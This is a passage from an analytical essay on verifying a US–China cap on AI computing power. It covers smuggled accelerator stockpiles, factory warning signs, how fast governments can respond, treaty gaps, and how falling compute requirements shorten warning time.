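The second row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of the accelerators smuggled into China through 2025, though many separate buyers hold them. The third uses an AI Futures Project estimate, quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, that China, with a year's preparation before a deal, could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. For almost four years, a state with that much computing power would gain little from a surge at Huawei's rate.

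Factory signs would not reveal the stockpile, because a state with no hidden accelerators would order the same HBM and restart the same lines. The signs could even mislead inspectors, who might see memory for only 200,000 H100-equivalents and conclude that the state was far short of Q when it was about to reach it. Inspectors would be safer assuming that the state already has as many accelerators as the sales records leave unexplained.

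The warning also comes after the stockpile is already in use. If the state starts both efforts on the same day, the stockpile is running in month 4 and finishes a 100-day training run in month 7. Under the cap, other governments accept the signs of the surge between months 5 and 8.

The surge could still expose the stockpile indirectly, because inspectors looking for the building that houses the new accelerators might find the old ones there too. A careful state would keep the two apart, or use the stockpile first and begin the surge only once it needed more.

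### Whether governments could respond in time

The warning time has to cover both the decision on a response and the response itself. Past controls on chip exports give some idea of how long governments take:

- The United States restricted HBM sales to China four months after news of the stockpiling broke, though officials had probably started work on the rule earlier.
- Full Dutch controls on advanced immersion machines came 20 months after the reported agreement with the United States and Japan.

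A single government that needs four months to act could do so in time in every factory case except the worst, in which lines are diverted during a boom. Under a long-standing cap, allies that need 20 months could act in time only against a new fab or new machines. In a boom, they could do so only against a new fab, and only if governments accepted the signs quickly.

Even a timely response can have little effect. Suppliers can refuse to deliver the machines a new fab still needs, but export controls would hardly affect a state that already has working lines and a stock of memory. Equipment controls also work slowly. The effect of the 2019 EUV ban on China's AI chips became obvious only around 2023.

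The remaining options are threats, sabotage, military strikes, or a race to catch up. A rival with similar idle lines would need 23 months from its own decision to reach Q, longer than the 15 to 18 months of warning. A rival with lines on Nvidia's scale would need about 12 or 13 months, so it could catch up, but the cap would no longer hold.

Treaty proposals barely cover this stage. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and don't say what response would deter a violation. *AI 2040*, a critique named after the scenario it attacks, argues that *Plan A* has no procedure for settling disputes between Washington and Beijing short of destroying each other's computing hardware. It also points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, while the only sign of a dangerous AI project may be a disputed expert judgement. The AI Futures Project replies that it deliberately chose a loose structure,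 that even this would be better than no deal, and that it would welcome an improved one.

The critique is persuasive about AI capabilities in general, but less so about production. Whether a company has an undeclared lithography machine or cannot account for 2 million HBM stacks is a question of fact. A treaty could list such facts in advance and set a response to each, such as an inspection within 30 days and an automatic halt to equipment deliveries if the state refuses the inspection. Governments would then not have to negotiate the first steps after a warning.

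An article in War on the Rocks considers a weaker bargain in which the United States and China keep competing but accept limited monitoring so that each can warn the other. This might be easier to agree on than a cap. But the market would stay as noisy as in the boom table, and a surge would not break any rule, so each country would mainly use a warning to start its own surge.

### If less computing power becomes enough

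All these figures set Q at 500,000 H100-equivalents, which may soon be far more than a state needs. Lowering Q to 50,000 would directly shorten the warning by about ten months in each factory case, and diverted lines under the cap would still give five to eight months. Lowering it further could remove at most one more month, because the state would still have to wait L months for its first accelerator.

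The indirect effect on D is worse. At Huawei's rate, a surge of 10,000 H100-equivalents lasts one week. It needs about 34,000 HBM stacks, worth perhaps $34 million, and no analyst would find that in export figures. The data centre would draw about 10 MW, which is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably find. A state would also have little reason to make new accelerators when it could quietly take 10,000 from universities and companies.

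How quickly Q might fall is uncertain. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much. If Q fell at that pace, it would drop from 500,000 to 10,000 in about seven years. If Q fell threefold a year, the drop would take about three and a half years.

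That measure covers running models, not training them, but the difference is shrinking. IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out that developers now use chips designed for running models, such as Nvidia's H20, to generate training data and for newer training methods. The H20 is more useful than its arithmetic speed suggests, so a limit in H100-equivalents undercounts it.

This is a serious problem for the more reassuring of the two tables. The signs are clearest when a cap has lasted ten years, but by then, at the current pace, Q would be below 2,000.

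A cap might slow the fall, though. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research so that an algorithm needing little hardware would not spread. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader suggests that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power.

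The 90% figure is only an assertion, but how fast Q falls depends heavily on it. If it were right and a cap removed that share of the progress, Q would take ten years to fall as far as it now falls in one, to about 280,000. Reaching that number would still take more than six months at Huawei's rate.
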